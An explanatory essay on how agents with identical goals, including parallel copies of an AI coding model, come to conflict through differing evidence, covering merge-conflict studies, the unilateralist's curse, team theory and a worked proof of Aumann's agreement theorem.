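# Belief differences among agents with the same goals, and the limits of Aumann's agreement theorem

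## Background: goals, beliefs and copies of one model

Agents that want exactly the same thing can still work against each other when they have seen different evidence. Economists have studied such agents since the 1950s, at first as members of a firm or other organisation. The same problem now arises for AI systems, because one model can run as many copies at once, each reading different material.

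Suppose a shop uses a program to look up and change prices in a database. Two copies of a model, A and B, are both told to make the program faster and keep the prices right. A opens the file with the lookup code and sees that every request goes to the database, so it adds a cache, which stores recent answers so that repeated requests can skip the database. Because a cached price can go out of date, A also rewrites the function that changes a price so that it deletes the cached answer each time. Meanwhile, B opens the file that handles new price lists and sees that it changes prices one by one, so it adds a function that writes a whole list to the database at once. B has never seen A's cache, so the new function does not clear it.

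Each change passes its tests on its own. Git, the tool programmers use to combine their edits, merges the two without reporting a conflict because they touch different lines. Then a customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the cache stores that price. A new price list lowers the price to 80 in the database, but the next customer still sees the cached price of 100.

The code in this case comes from Xia, Wu and Park (2026), *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, though their two workers have separate tasks and no shared instruction. In tasks they built around 12 functions of Django, a widely used web framework, a script changed how a function worked while the model GPT-5.5, unaware of the change, wrote code that called it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the finished change rescued 89 of the 108. But Xia and colleagues found only one such failure in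 834 runs on 417 pairs of tasks from Django's real development history. They suspect that human review had already made those changes compatible, so the everyday rate is unknown. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a replay of changes that were open at the same time, in which 119 of 601 pairs from the same coding agent clashed. This is only a rough hint of the everyday rate, because the sample was not random and the figure covers only overlapping edits, which Git does catch.

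### Three sources of conflict

Ui (2008) writes in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that the members of an organisation typically control different actions, base their decisions on different information, and have different goals. Controlling different actions is not harmful in itself, but someone has to coordinate those actions. Two agents can therefore come into conflict because they have different goals or different beliefs, or, if they share both, because they have no rule for who does what.

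Agents' goals differ when they answer to different people. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 155 pairs of programming tasks in which each of two agents serves a developer with a separate request. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while the other wants it in descending order, and both requests require changing the same line. Every pair has a solution that satisfies both requests. When the two requests competed for the same code, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and given both requests solved 62% of the pairs, while two agents unaware of each other solved 16%. When the two pieces of work only had to fit together at a shared interface, the single agent solved 86% and the two agents solved 57%. The drop cannot be attributed to divided goals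 alone, because the single agent knew both requests while each of the two agents knew only its own.

Agents who agree about everything can also fail to coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. Both want only to meet. If the store has four floors, they could meet equally well on any of them, and neither can tell from the floor plan which one to choose.

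Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. An instance claimed a task by writing a small text file, and any other instance that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. While many separate tests were failing, the instances worked on different ones. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect one giant task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and only the rest with the new one. This gave the instances different evidence, so they found different bugs and stopped overwriting each other's work.

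Two agents have the same goals when they rank all outcomes identically, so any conflict between them must come from different beliefs, as in the price program, or from a lack of coordination. Economists call such a group a team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory of teams with Jacob Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. The common beliefs must be the ones they start with, since different information will usually lead them to different beliefs. Ui points out that more information always helps a group with one goal but can do harm among agents with different goals.

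In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents, including pairs of copies of one model, build different features of the same program and exchange messages as they worked. They read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In a typical wrong expectation, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. The two agents' beliefs differed because one of them failed to use evidence it had received. The classical theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that agents never ignore evidence.

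### How a Bayesian agent believes and chooses

Those idealised agents are Bayesian, named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of the core ideas. A Bayesian agent assigns each possibility a probability, a number that measures how strongly the agent believes in it. Probabilities are never negative, and together they add up to 1. The agent's probabilities before it takes a piece of evidence into account are its prior, and those afterwards are its posterior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent gets from prior to posterior by setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplying the others by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The remaining possibilities keep their proportions, so if one was twice as probable as another before, it still is.

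Suppose that, before writing its function, B assigns a probability of 0.4 to the finished price program containing a cache. The project folder has a list of planned work, which has a 50% chance of mentioning a cache if the program will contain one, and no chance otherwise. B reads the list and finds no mention of a cache.

| Possibility | Prior | After ruling out | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache coming, on the list | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
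| Cache coming, not on the list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| No cache coming, not on the list | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so B divides each by 0.8, and its probability of a cache falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A may also have started at 0.4, but A has since written the cache, so A's probability is now 1.

Beliefs turn into choices by way of expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. An act leads to outcome x₁ if event E₁ is the case, to x₂ if E₂ is the case, and so on, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each event is:

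EU = p(E₁)u(x₁) + p(E₂)u(x₂) + …

According to the prevailing theory of rational choice, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this theory and its rivals.

Suppose A and B both assign a utility of 10 to a fast update with correct prices, 7 to a slow update with correct prices, and 0 to wrong prices. B can send the new prices one at a time through the existing function, which is slow but gives correct prices with or without a cache, for a utility of 7. Writing all the new prices directly has a utility of 10 if there is no cache and 0 if there is one. Before B read the list of planned work, it assigned a probability of 0.6 to there being no cache, so writing directly had an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B would have chosen the slow route. After reading the list,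 B raises that probability to 0.75, which gives an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and writes directly. A, who knows about the cache, would give the same act an expected utility of 0. B switched from the safe act to the harmful one by updating correctly on an accurate document.

Two agents have the same goals only if they rank gambles, as well as outcomes, in the same order. An agent that valued the slow update at 9 would rank the three outcomes in the same order as A and B, but with B's posterior it would choose the slow update. Agents that rank gambles identically have the same utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature.

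### Information partitions and common knowledge

Economists use an information partition to describe what an agent's evidence rules out, which is the first step in an update. They begin with a set of possible states of the world, each a full description of everything relevant. An agent's partition divides these states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell. The price program example needs four states, because A either adds a cache or does not, and B either adds its new function or does not. A knows about the cache but not about B's function, so the two states with a cache form one cell of A's partition and the two without it form the other. B knows about its function but not about the cache, so B's partition groups the same four states by whether B adds the function.

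*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with four states, α, β, γ and δ, each with a prior probability of 1/4. Agent 1's cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, and agent 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}. Suppose the true state is α, and both agents assess the probability that the state is either α or δ. Agent 1 learns that the state is α or β, which now have probability 1/2 each. Only α belongs to the event, so agent 1's posterior is 1/2. Agent 2 learns that the state is α, β or γ, which now have probability 1/3 each, so agent 2's posterior is 1/3. The agents reach different answers even though they had the same prior and both updated correctly.

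Partitions also give knowledge a precise meaning. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state in the agent's cell. When the true state is α, both agents know that it is not δ. But agent 2 cannot rule out γ, and in γ, agent 1 could not rule out δ. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows the state is not δ.

A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from everyone merely knowing a fact, using the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may have heard the news privately and suppose that nobody else has. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know it, they all know that the others know it, and so on. Similarly, two copies of a model that happen to open the same file both know what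 it contains, but each may not know that the other has read it. Aumann needed the concept of common knowledge for his theorem that two people with the same prior cannot have different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge between them.

### What two instances share

An instance is one running process of an AI model. Many instances can run at once on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model responds to any input. Two instances are copies if they have the same weights, and this is also the main reason to expect them to have the same goals. Instances often share their opening instructions too. Carlini, for example, started every session from the same prompt file.

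Instances of the same model have different contexts. An instance's context is the text it works from, which consists of instructions, conversation, documents and its own earlier output. In ordinary use the weights do not change while an instance works, so anything it learns about its task along the way has to be in its context. Each of Carlini's sessions began in a fresh container, a sealed-off working environment, with no context from earlier sessions, and the new instance spent a good deal of time finding out the state of the work.

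Random sampling also makes instances differ. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with identical contexts can therefore write different words. Each instance's words are added to its own context, so their contexts then differ even if they were given the same documents.

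Instances of one model may or may not share memory. Some developers give their systems a store of notes outside the context that an instance can read later, and the developer decides whether several instances share one store. Carlini told his instances to keep progress files up to date in their shared project. But each instance edited its own copy of the project and saw the others' changes only when it fetched them, so even with a shared store, an instance sometimes did not know what another had just done.

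In Bayesian terms, each copy's context supplies its evidence. The weights the copies share are the obvious candidate for a common prior, but showing that they amount to one requires an argument.

Copies matter to discussions of AI risk partly because there could be so many of them. Some argue that many copies would coordinate better than people do because they would all have the same goals. Their coordination would also depend on how their beliefs change once they have read different things.

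## How agents with one goal come to choose conflicting actions

Two agents with the same goal and the same starting beliefs can favor conflicting actions after each reads a single line of evidence. Suppose a program keeps crashing because of a fault in one of two files. Repair X rewrites one file and repair Y rewrites the other. Agents A and B both want the crashes to stop, and both start with a probability of 0.5 that X is the right repair. Each then reads one private signal, such as an entry in an error log that the other has not opened. Each signal points to the right repair 80% of the time, and the two signals' errors are independent.

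The two repairs start out equally likely, so an agent whose signal points to X assigns X a posterior probability of 0.8 and chooses it. Both agents choose the right repair with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both choose the wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They choose opposite repairs with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In that case, one agent is wrong about the program, but neither has reasoned badly, because each agent's evidence supports a probability of 0.8 for the repair it chose.

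The agents choose opposite repairs less often when each has more evidence. If each agent reads three signals and follows the majority, it is right when all three or exactly two are correct, which has a probability of 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The agents then choose opposite repairs in 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19%, of cases. With five signals each, the figure is about 11%. The agents agreed completely before they read anything, so their disagreement first rises with evidence and then falls.

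More evidence helps the agents agree only if it is correlated with the truth. Suppose the log entries come from the wrong machine and point to either file at random, but both agents still treat them as 80% reliable. The agents will then choose opposite repairs half the time, no matter how many entries they read. They can also become very confident in those choices. Three random entries all point to the same file one time in four, and an agent that reads three such entries assigns a probability of 0.98 to the corresponding repair being correct.

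Agents can also agree and be wrong. If A and B read the same log entry, they never choose opposite repairs, but they are both wrong in 20% of cases, compared with 4% when they read different entries.

### When a mismatch does harm

How much the agents' disagreement matters depends on what happens when they make different repairs. The tables below show the utility of each combination of repairs, which is the same for both agents because they share one goal. In all three tables, X is the right repair. If Y were right, X and Y would be swapped in each table.

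In the mildest case, rewriting a healthy file changes nothing, so the crashes stop as long as one agent picks the right file.

| Harmless mismatch | B makes repair X | B makes repair Y |
|---|---|---|
| A makes repair X | 10 | 10 |
| A makes repair Y | 10 | 0 |

Disagreement helps here because one agent can be right when the other is wrong. When each agent has its own private signal, at least one is right 96% of the time, and the expected utility is 9.6. If both had read the same entry, the expected utility would be 8.

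Now suppose both files contain a fault, but one file causes most of the crashes. Repairing it is worth 7 and repairing the other is worth 3.

| Duplicated work | B makes repair X | B makes repair Y |
|---|---|---|
| A makes repair X | 7 | 10 |
| A makes repair Y | 10 | 3 |

In this case agreement hurts the agents, as it did when Carlini's 16 instances all fixed the same bug. If each agent follows its one signal, the expected utility is 7.8. With three signals each, their beliefs are more accurate, but the expected utility falls to 7.5. The agents more often agree on which fault is worse, and because nobody has divided the work, they leave the other fault alone.

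Finally, suppose the crashes come from a memory limit that is either too low or too high. Repair X raises the limit and repair Y lowers it. If the agents disagree, each keeps reversing the other's change and restarting the program, which locks out the customers.

| Actions that undo each other | B makes repair X | B makes repair Y |
|---|---|---|
| A makes repair X | 10 | −10 |
| A makes repair Y | −10 | 0 |

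With one signal each, the agents' expected utility is 0.64 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 3.2. With three signals each, it rises to about 6.2. If B had left the limit unchanged and A had followed its single signal, the expected utility would have been 8. In the one-signal case, adding a second agent with the same goal and equally good evidence therefore reduced expected utility from 8 to 3.2.

### The unilateralist's curse

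Some actions take effect as soon as any one agent takes them. If five agents can each publish a document or delete a shared archive, one of them can do so even if the other four decide against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the planet.

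In their model, an action has a true value V, which no agent knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. When V is negative, an agent acts wrongly if its error is greater than −V, which has probability 1 − F(−V). Everyone refrains with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one agent acts is

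P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, then F(1) is about 0.84 and a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly rises to about 58% with five agents and about 97% with twenty.

The average of the five estimates will usually be close to the true value of −1, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. The highest of five lies on average about 1.16 above the true value, so the agent who holds it typically thinks that this harmful action is slightly good. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or optimistic by temperament. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

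The curse also leads agents to block good actions. If any one of five agents can block an action worth +1, at least one will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, though they note that some reflect national interests.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people usually imposed their choice on a group too often, even when everyone wanted the same thing. Its eight experiments had 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. One experiment was a game with a prize in one of two boxes, which Baldava later rebuilt as a computer model in *Unilateralist*. Each member of the group has a private clue of known reliability, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Across the experiments, people imposed their choice too often because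 they acted on evidence that only slightly favoured acting, even though others might know more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome had the opposite effect, and reduced the problem when only a few people could impose the choice and they knew that the stakes were high.

### Remedies, and what caution costs

The agents can reduce this risk by sharing their information. If five agents average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to about 0.45, and they take the harmful action only about 1% of the time. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, communication takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is the action in dispute, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a dangerous discovery.

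Agents can also correct for the curse without communicating. An agent's choice only matters if nobody else acts, so it should judge the action's likely value by assuming that everyone else's estimate was too low for them to act. This gives a lower value than its own estimate alone, so it should require a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of actions also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents, 1 for four and about 1.13 for five.

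Alternatively, the agents can keep their own opinions and defer only in how they act. Bostrom and colleagues offer the deliberately silly rule that only the tallest agent may decide. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to act only if one expects a majority to be in favour. The table compares the remedies for five agents.

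| Rule | Takes an action worth −1 | Misses an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each acts if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| One appointed agent decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that the curse affects only agents who take their own evidence at face value. Suppose each of five agents has a signal that is 80% reliable about whether an action is good, and each plans to act if its signal is favourable. An agent's decision to act on a favourable signal changes the outcome only if the other four signals are unfavourable. In that case, the probability that the action is good is 1/65, so the agent should not act. But if every agent reasons this way, nobody acts. The others' inaction is then no longer evidence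 that their signals are unfavourable, and the agent should trust its own signal after all.

Agents can escape this circle by choosing at random whether to act. For 15 agents with signals that are 75% reliable, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* derives a rule under which an agent with a favourable signal acts with a probability of about 15%. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a bad action from 99% to about 43%, but a single appointed agent would take it only 25% of the time, and a majority vote less than 2%.

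An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that identical agents who cannot communicate will all use the same rule, and that the best such rule may be random. This matters for copies of a model, which can do better if something in their contexts tells them apart. For example, if each copy has a different number, they can let the one with the lowest number decide, just as a group of agents could let its tallest member decide.

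The main objection is that caution has drawbacks too. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access presumably thought this would be wrong. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that pressure to defer still exists, since people who act alone risk punishment and lost funding. Improving on the usual way of doing things is also hard, so the paper concludes that a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further.

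The table above shows roughly when this objection succeeds. Suppose every action is worth either +1 or −1, and agents act on their raw estimates. Five agents acting independently then do better than one appointed agent if good opportunities outnumber bad ones by more than about 2.6 to 1. They do better than a majority vote only if the ratio is above about 18 to 1. So the objection is fairly strong against handing the decision to one agent, but much weaker against voting, at least when a vote takes little time and effort.

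Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but doubts that the curse matters everywhere. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most in areas without such safeguards, such as rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. Armstrong puts future AI in all three groups.

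The figures also assume independent errors. If all five agents made exactly the same error, they would take the harmful action 16% of the time, like a single agent, but voting and averaging would no longer help. *Making better decisions in groups* warns that people with similar past experience gain less from pooling their opinions, and copies of a model have the same training.

### Team theory

In all these cases, agents can do badly by acting on their own best judgement, and they do better with a rule that settles in advance who acts on which evidence. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the formal study of such rules, which became team theory. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, states the general problem. Each agent controls certain decisions and receives some information about a state of the world θ, for which there is a prior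 probability distribution. Call agent i's information yᵢ, and let its rule γᵢ assign an action to everything it might learn. The team chooses all the rules together, before any information arrives, to maximise

E[u(γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ), θ)]

where E stands for the expected value. There is only one payoff function u, because the agents have the same goals. But each rule can depend only on that agent's own information.

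The two repairs make a small team problem. These are the expected utilities of four pairs of rules, with one signal per agent:

| Rules | Harmless mismatch | Duplicated work | Actions that undo each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own signal | 9.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Both follow the same signal | 8 | 6.2 | 8 |
| A always makes repair X, B always makes repair Y | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Both always make repair X | 5 | 5 | 5 |

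Both agents can follow the same signal only if both can see it. Ui reports that, in a class of problems the economist Jacques Crémer studied, a team does better with shared information than with separate information exactly when the agents' actions are complements. Actions are complements when increasing one makes increasing the other more valuable. In the table, too, a shared signal beats separate signals only where the agents need to match.

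The table also helps explain how extra evidence could lower the expected utility from 7.8 to 7.5 in the case of duplicated work. More information never hurts a team that chooses the best rules for the information it has, because the team can always ignore a signal. Here the team should ignore all the signals and split the work, and the loss came from letting each agent follow its own opinion instead.

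An agent's best action therefore depends on the other agents' rules as well as its own beliefs. In the memory limit case, the two repairs undo each other. Suppose each agent must make one of them, and A's signal points to Y, so A gives Y a 0.8 probability of being the right repair. If B follows its own signal, repair Y has an expected utility of 3.2 for A and repair X has −5.2, so A should choose Y. But if B always makes repair X, choosing Y leads to a certain clash, worth −10, while choosing X has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A should then choose X, even though it still thinks X is probably the wrong repair.

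Knowing the other agent's rule is not always enough either. If both agents follow their own signals, they get 3.2, and neither can improve the result by changing only its own rule. If both always make repair X, they get 5, and again neither can improve the result alone. Team theorists call such a pair of rules person-by-person optimal. The team's best rules always have this property, but much worse rules can have it too, and agents who each correctly adapt to the other can get stuck with them.

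Radner found conditions under which this cannot happen. The main one, as Ui explains, is that the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions. Concave means that a compromise between two sets of actions is worth at least as much as the two are worth on average. A choice between two repairs allows no compromise, so Radner's result does not apply to it.

Smoothness matters too, as a numerical version of Arrow's example shows. One manager makes bicycle frames and another makes sets of wheels. Each has between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely, and knows only their own supply. They can send parts to a factory for assembly or sell them elsewhere for 0.3 each. A complete bicycle is worth 1, but a part sent to the factory without a match is worth nothing. The best rule is for each manager to send everything up to a ceiling and sell the rest. If both use a ceiling of 70, neither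 gains by changing it alone, but lowering both ceilings to 40 would raise their expected gain over selling all the parts separately from about 5.1 to 6.9. The payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the factory receives equal numbers of frames and wheel sets.

The managers can find the ceiling of 40 without communicating because both know how likely each supply is. Good rules can be harder to find in other cases. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied whether two distant agents with different information can always reach compatible decisions without communicating. The question is easy to settle when each agent has two options, but it is NP-complete once one of them has three or more, so no known method answers it quickly in every large case.

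## Aumann's agreement theorem and its proof

When the two agents in the repair example choose opposite repairs, neither knows what the other has seen. If A learned that B gave repair Y a probability of 0.8, A could work out that B's signal pointed to Y, and would weigh that against its own signal. Aumann's 1976 theorem extends this reasoning. If agents have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, however different the agents' evidence. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the right definitions are in place, chiefly that of common knowledge.

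### The theorem in symbols

Call the set of states Ω and the common prior p. If the true state is ω, agent 1 learns only that the state lies in P₁(ω), the cell of agent 1's partition that contains ω. Agent 1's posterior for an event E is then

q₁(ω) = p(E ∩ P₁(ω)) / p(P₁(ω))

where E ∩ P₁(ω) is the set of states that belong to both the event and the cell. Agent 2's posterior, q₂(ω), has the same form but uses agent 2's cell. Every cell must have a positive prior probability, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero. For any two numbers a and b, the theorem is:

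If it is common knowledge in state ω that q₁ = a and q₂ = b, then a = b.

### The meet of two partitions

Aumann replaced the infinite list of conditions for common knowledge with a single one. The meet of two partitions is the finest partition in which every cell is both a union of cells from the first partition and a union of cells from the second. A fact is common knowledge in state ω if it holds in every state in the cell of the meet that contains ω.

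Suppose someone rolls a die. Agent 1 learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the roll, and agent 2 learns which of {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6} contains it. The roll is 1. To find the cell of the meet that contains 1, we start with agent 1's cell, {1, 2}. We then add every cell of agent 2's partition that overlaps it, which gives {1, 2, 3, 4}. Every cell of agent 1's partition that overlaps this larger set is already inside it, so {1, 2, 3, 4} is a cell of the meet. The other cell is {5, 6}.

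Each step of this search adds one more "knows that". Agent 1 knows a fact if it holds throughout {1, 2}. For all agent 1 knows, agent 2's cell could be {1, 3} or {2, 4}, so agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows the fact only if it holds throughout both. For agent 1 to know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows it, the fact must hold throughout every one of agent 1's cells that overlaps either of those two. Once the set stops growing, further steps add no new states, so a fact that holds throughout the set also meets the condition for every additional "knows that".

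It is therefore common knowledge that the roll is 4 or lower. Both agents also know that the roll is not 4, but this is not common knowledge. Agent 1 cannot rule out a 2, and if the roll were 2, agent 2 could not rule out a 4.

### The proof

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

1. It is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is a, so agent 1's posterior is a in every state in M.
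2. M consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition. Call them C₁, …, Cₖ. They do not overlap.
3. In each of these cells, p(E ∩ Cⱼ) / p(Cⱼ) = a, so p(E ∩ Cⱼ) = a × p(Cⱼ).
4. Adding up these equations over all the cells gives p(E ∩ M) = a × p(M).
5. M also consists of whole cells of agent 2's partition, and agent 2's posterior is b in all of them. The same steps give p(E ∩ M) = b × p(M).
6. Since p(M) is positive, a = b.

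The fourth step is the most important, and it uses a fact about averages. If 30% of the people on every floor of an office building wear glasses, then 30% of the people in the building do, however many work on each floor. It is then impossible for 50% of the people in every age group in that building to wear glasses, because the figure for the building would have to be 50%. The floors correspond to agent 1's cells and the age groups to agent 2's.

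In the die example, let E be the event that the roll is 1 or 4. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in both {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2's is 1/2 in both {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The agents have learned different things, but their posteriors are equal and common knowledge.

The proof also shows that the agents must agree on the value p(E ∩ M) / p(M), the probability that someone would assign to E if they knew only what is common knowledge between the two. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) shows that posteriors must still be close when common knowledge is only approximate.

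### Why knowing each other's posteriors is not enough

Aumann's example shows how much the theorem depends on common knowledge. There are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. The true state is α, and the event is {α, δ}.

| State | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
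| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

The two agents know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so agent 2 knows it. Agent 1 knows that the state is α or β, and agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in both, so agent 1 knows that too.

Their posteriors are not common knowledge, because agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 has ruled out δ, where agent 2's posterior would be 1. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior. The meet has only one cell, which contains all four states, and agent 2's posterior varies within it, so the proof fails for agent 2 at its first step. Agent 2's average posterior is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as agent 1's.

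The disagreement ends if the agents announce their posteriors, even though each already knows the other's. Suppose agent 2 announces 1/3. Both now know, and know that the other knows, that the state is not δ. Agent 1 then announces that its posterior is still 1/2. If the state were γ, agent 1 would have worked this out from agent 2's announcement, and its posterior would have fallen to 0. Agent 2 can therefore rule out γ, which raises its posterior to 1/2.

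### From probabilities to decisions

Agents with the same goal often need to agree on what to do, not only on how likely something is. Bacharach (1985), in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model of knowledge*, and Cave independently extended the theorem to decisions. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, retell a story that Aumann attributed to Bacharach. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, investigate a murder separately. They trained at the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusions from the same clues. The night before they must decide, they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but share no clues. If those plans are common knowledge when they part, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

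Here a decision rule D replaces the prior. It assigns an action to each set of states that an agent might consider possible. Agents are like-minded if they use the same rule. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, points out that they must also have the same interests, as two doctors do when they treat one patient. Otherwise, one agent's decision would be a poor guide to what the other should do.

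The proof also needs a replacement for the averaging step, and Bacharach used a version of the sure-thing principle, due to the statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In symbols, if the sets C₁, …, Cₖ do not overlap and D(Cⱼ) = x for each of them, then D(C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) = x, where the union C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ contains all the states in any of the sets.

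Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 will choose x and agent 2 will choose y. Agent 1 chooses x in each of its cells within M, so D(M) = x. Agent 2 chooses y in each of its cells within M, so D(M) = y. The rule gives only one action for M, so x = y.

Cave noted that choosing the act with the highest expected utility satisfies this condition (reported in Tarbush 2016, *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results*). An act's expected utility over several cells is a weighted average of its expected utilities in each, so an act that is best in every cell is best overall. Agents with the same prior and utilities are therefore like-minded if they also break ties the same way.

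Suppose A's signal points to repair X and B's to repair Y, and each tells the other which repair it thinks is right. The two signals cancel out, so both agents return to a probability of 0.5, and a shared tie-breaking rule leads them to choose the same repair. Choosing the same repair helps if the two repairs would undo each other, but not if both files contain a fault and the agents should divide the work.

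### The objection of Moses and Nachum

Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that Bacharach's condition requires a decision for situations that no agent in the model can be in. The rule must assign an action to the union of two of an agent's cells. But cells of a partition never overlap, so the union is never one of that agent's cells.

*Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case* (Samet, 2010) explains why it is hard to imagine the agent simply knowing less. Suppose Alice knows in one state that the butler is innocent, but does not know it in another. In the second state, she knows that she does not know it. In the first, she does not know this, because it is false there. She therefore knows something in each state that she does not know in the other, so she does not simply know less in either one.

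Moses and Nachum supported the objection with a counterexample. The detectives Columbo and Maigret have three suspects, A, B and C, and follow the same rule:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have cleared exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you have cleared nobody, arrest nobody.

Maigret has no clues. Columbo has cleared either B or C, and Maigret knows this but doesn't know which. Columbo will arrest A in either case, while Maigret will arrest nobody. All this can be common knowledge, so two detectives who follow the same rule can openly disagree about what to do.

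The rule violates Bacharach's condition because it recommends arresting A in each of Columbo's two cells but not in their union, which is Maigret's cell. Moses and Nachum argued that this does not make the rule unreasonable. Maigret knows that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but not which. Columbo could not have only this information, because he would know whom he had cleared.

The objection matters for rules of thumb like this one, but it matters little when agents maximize expected utility. If arresting A had the highest expected utility in both of Columbo's cells, it would also have the highest expected utility for Maigret. The calculation uses only the prior and the utilities, so it does not matter whether Columbo could ever be in Maigret's position.

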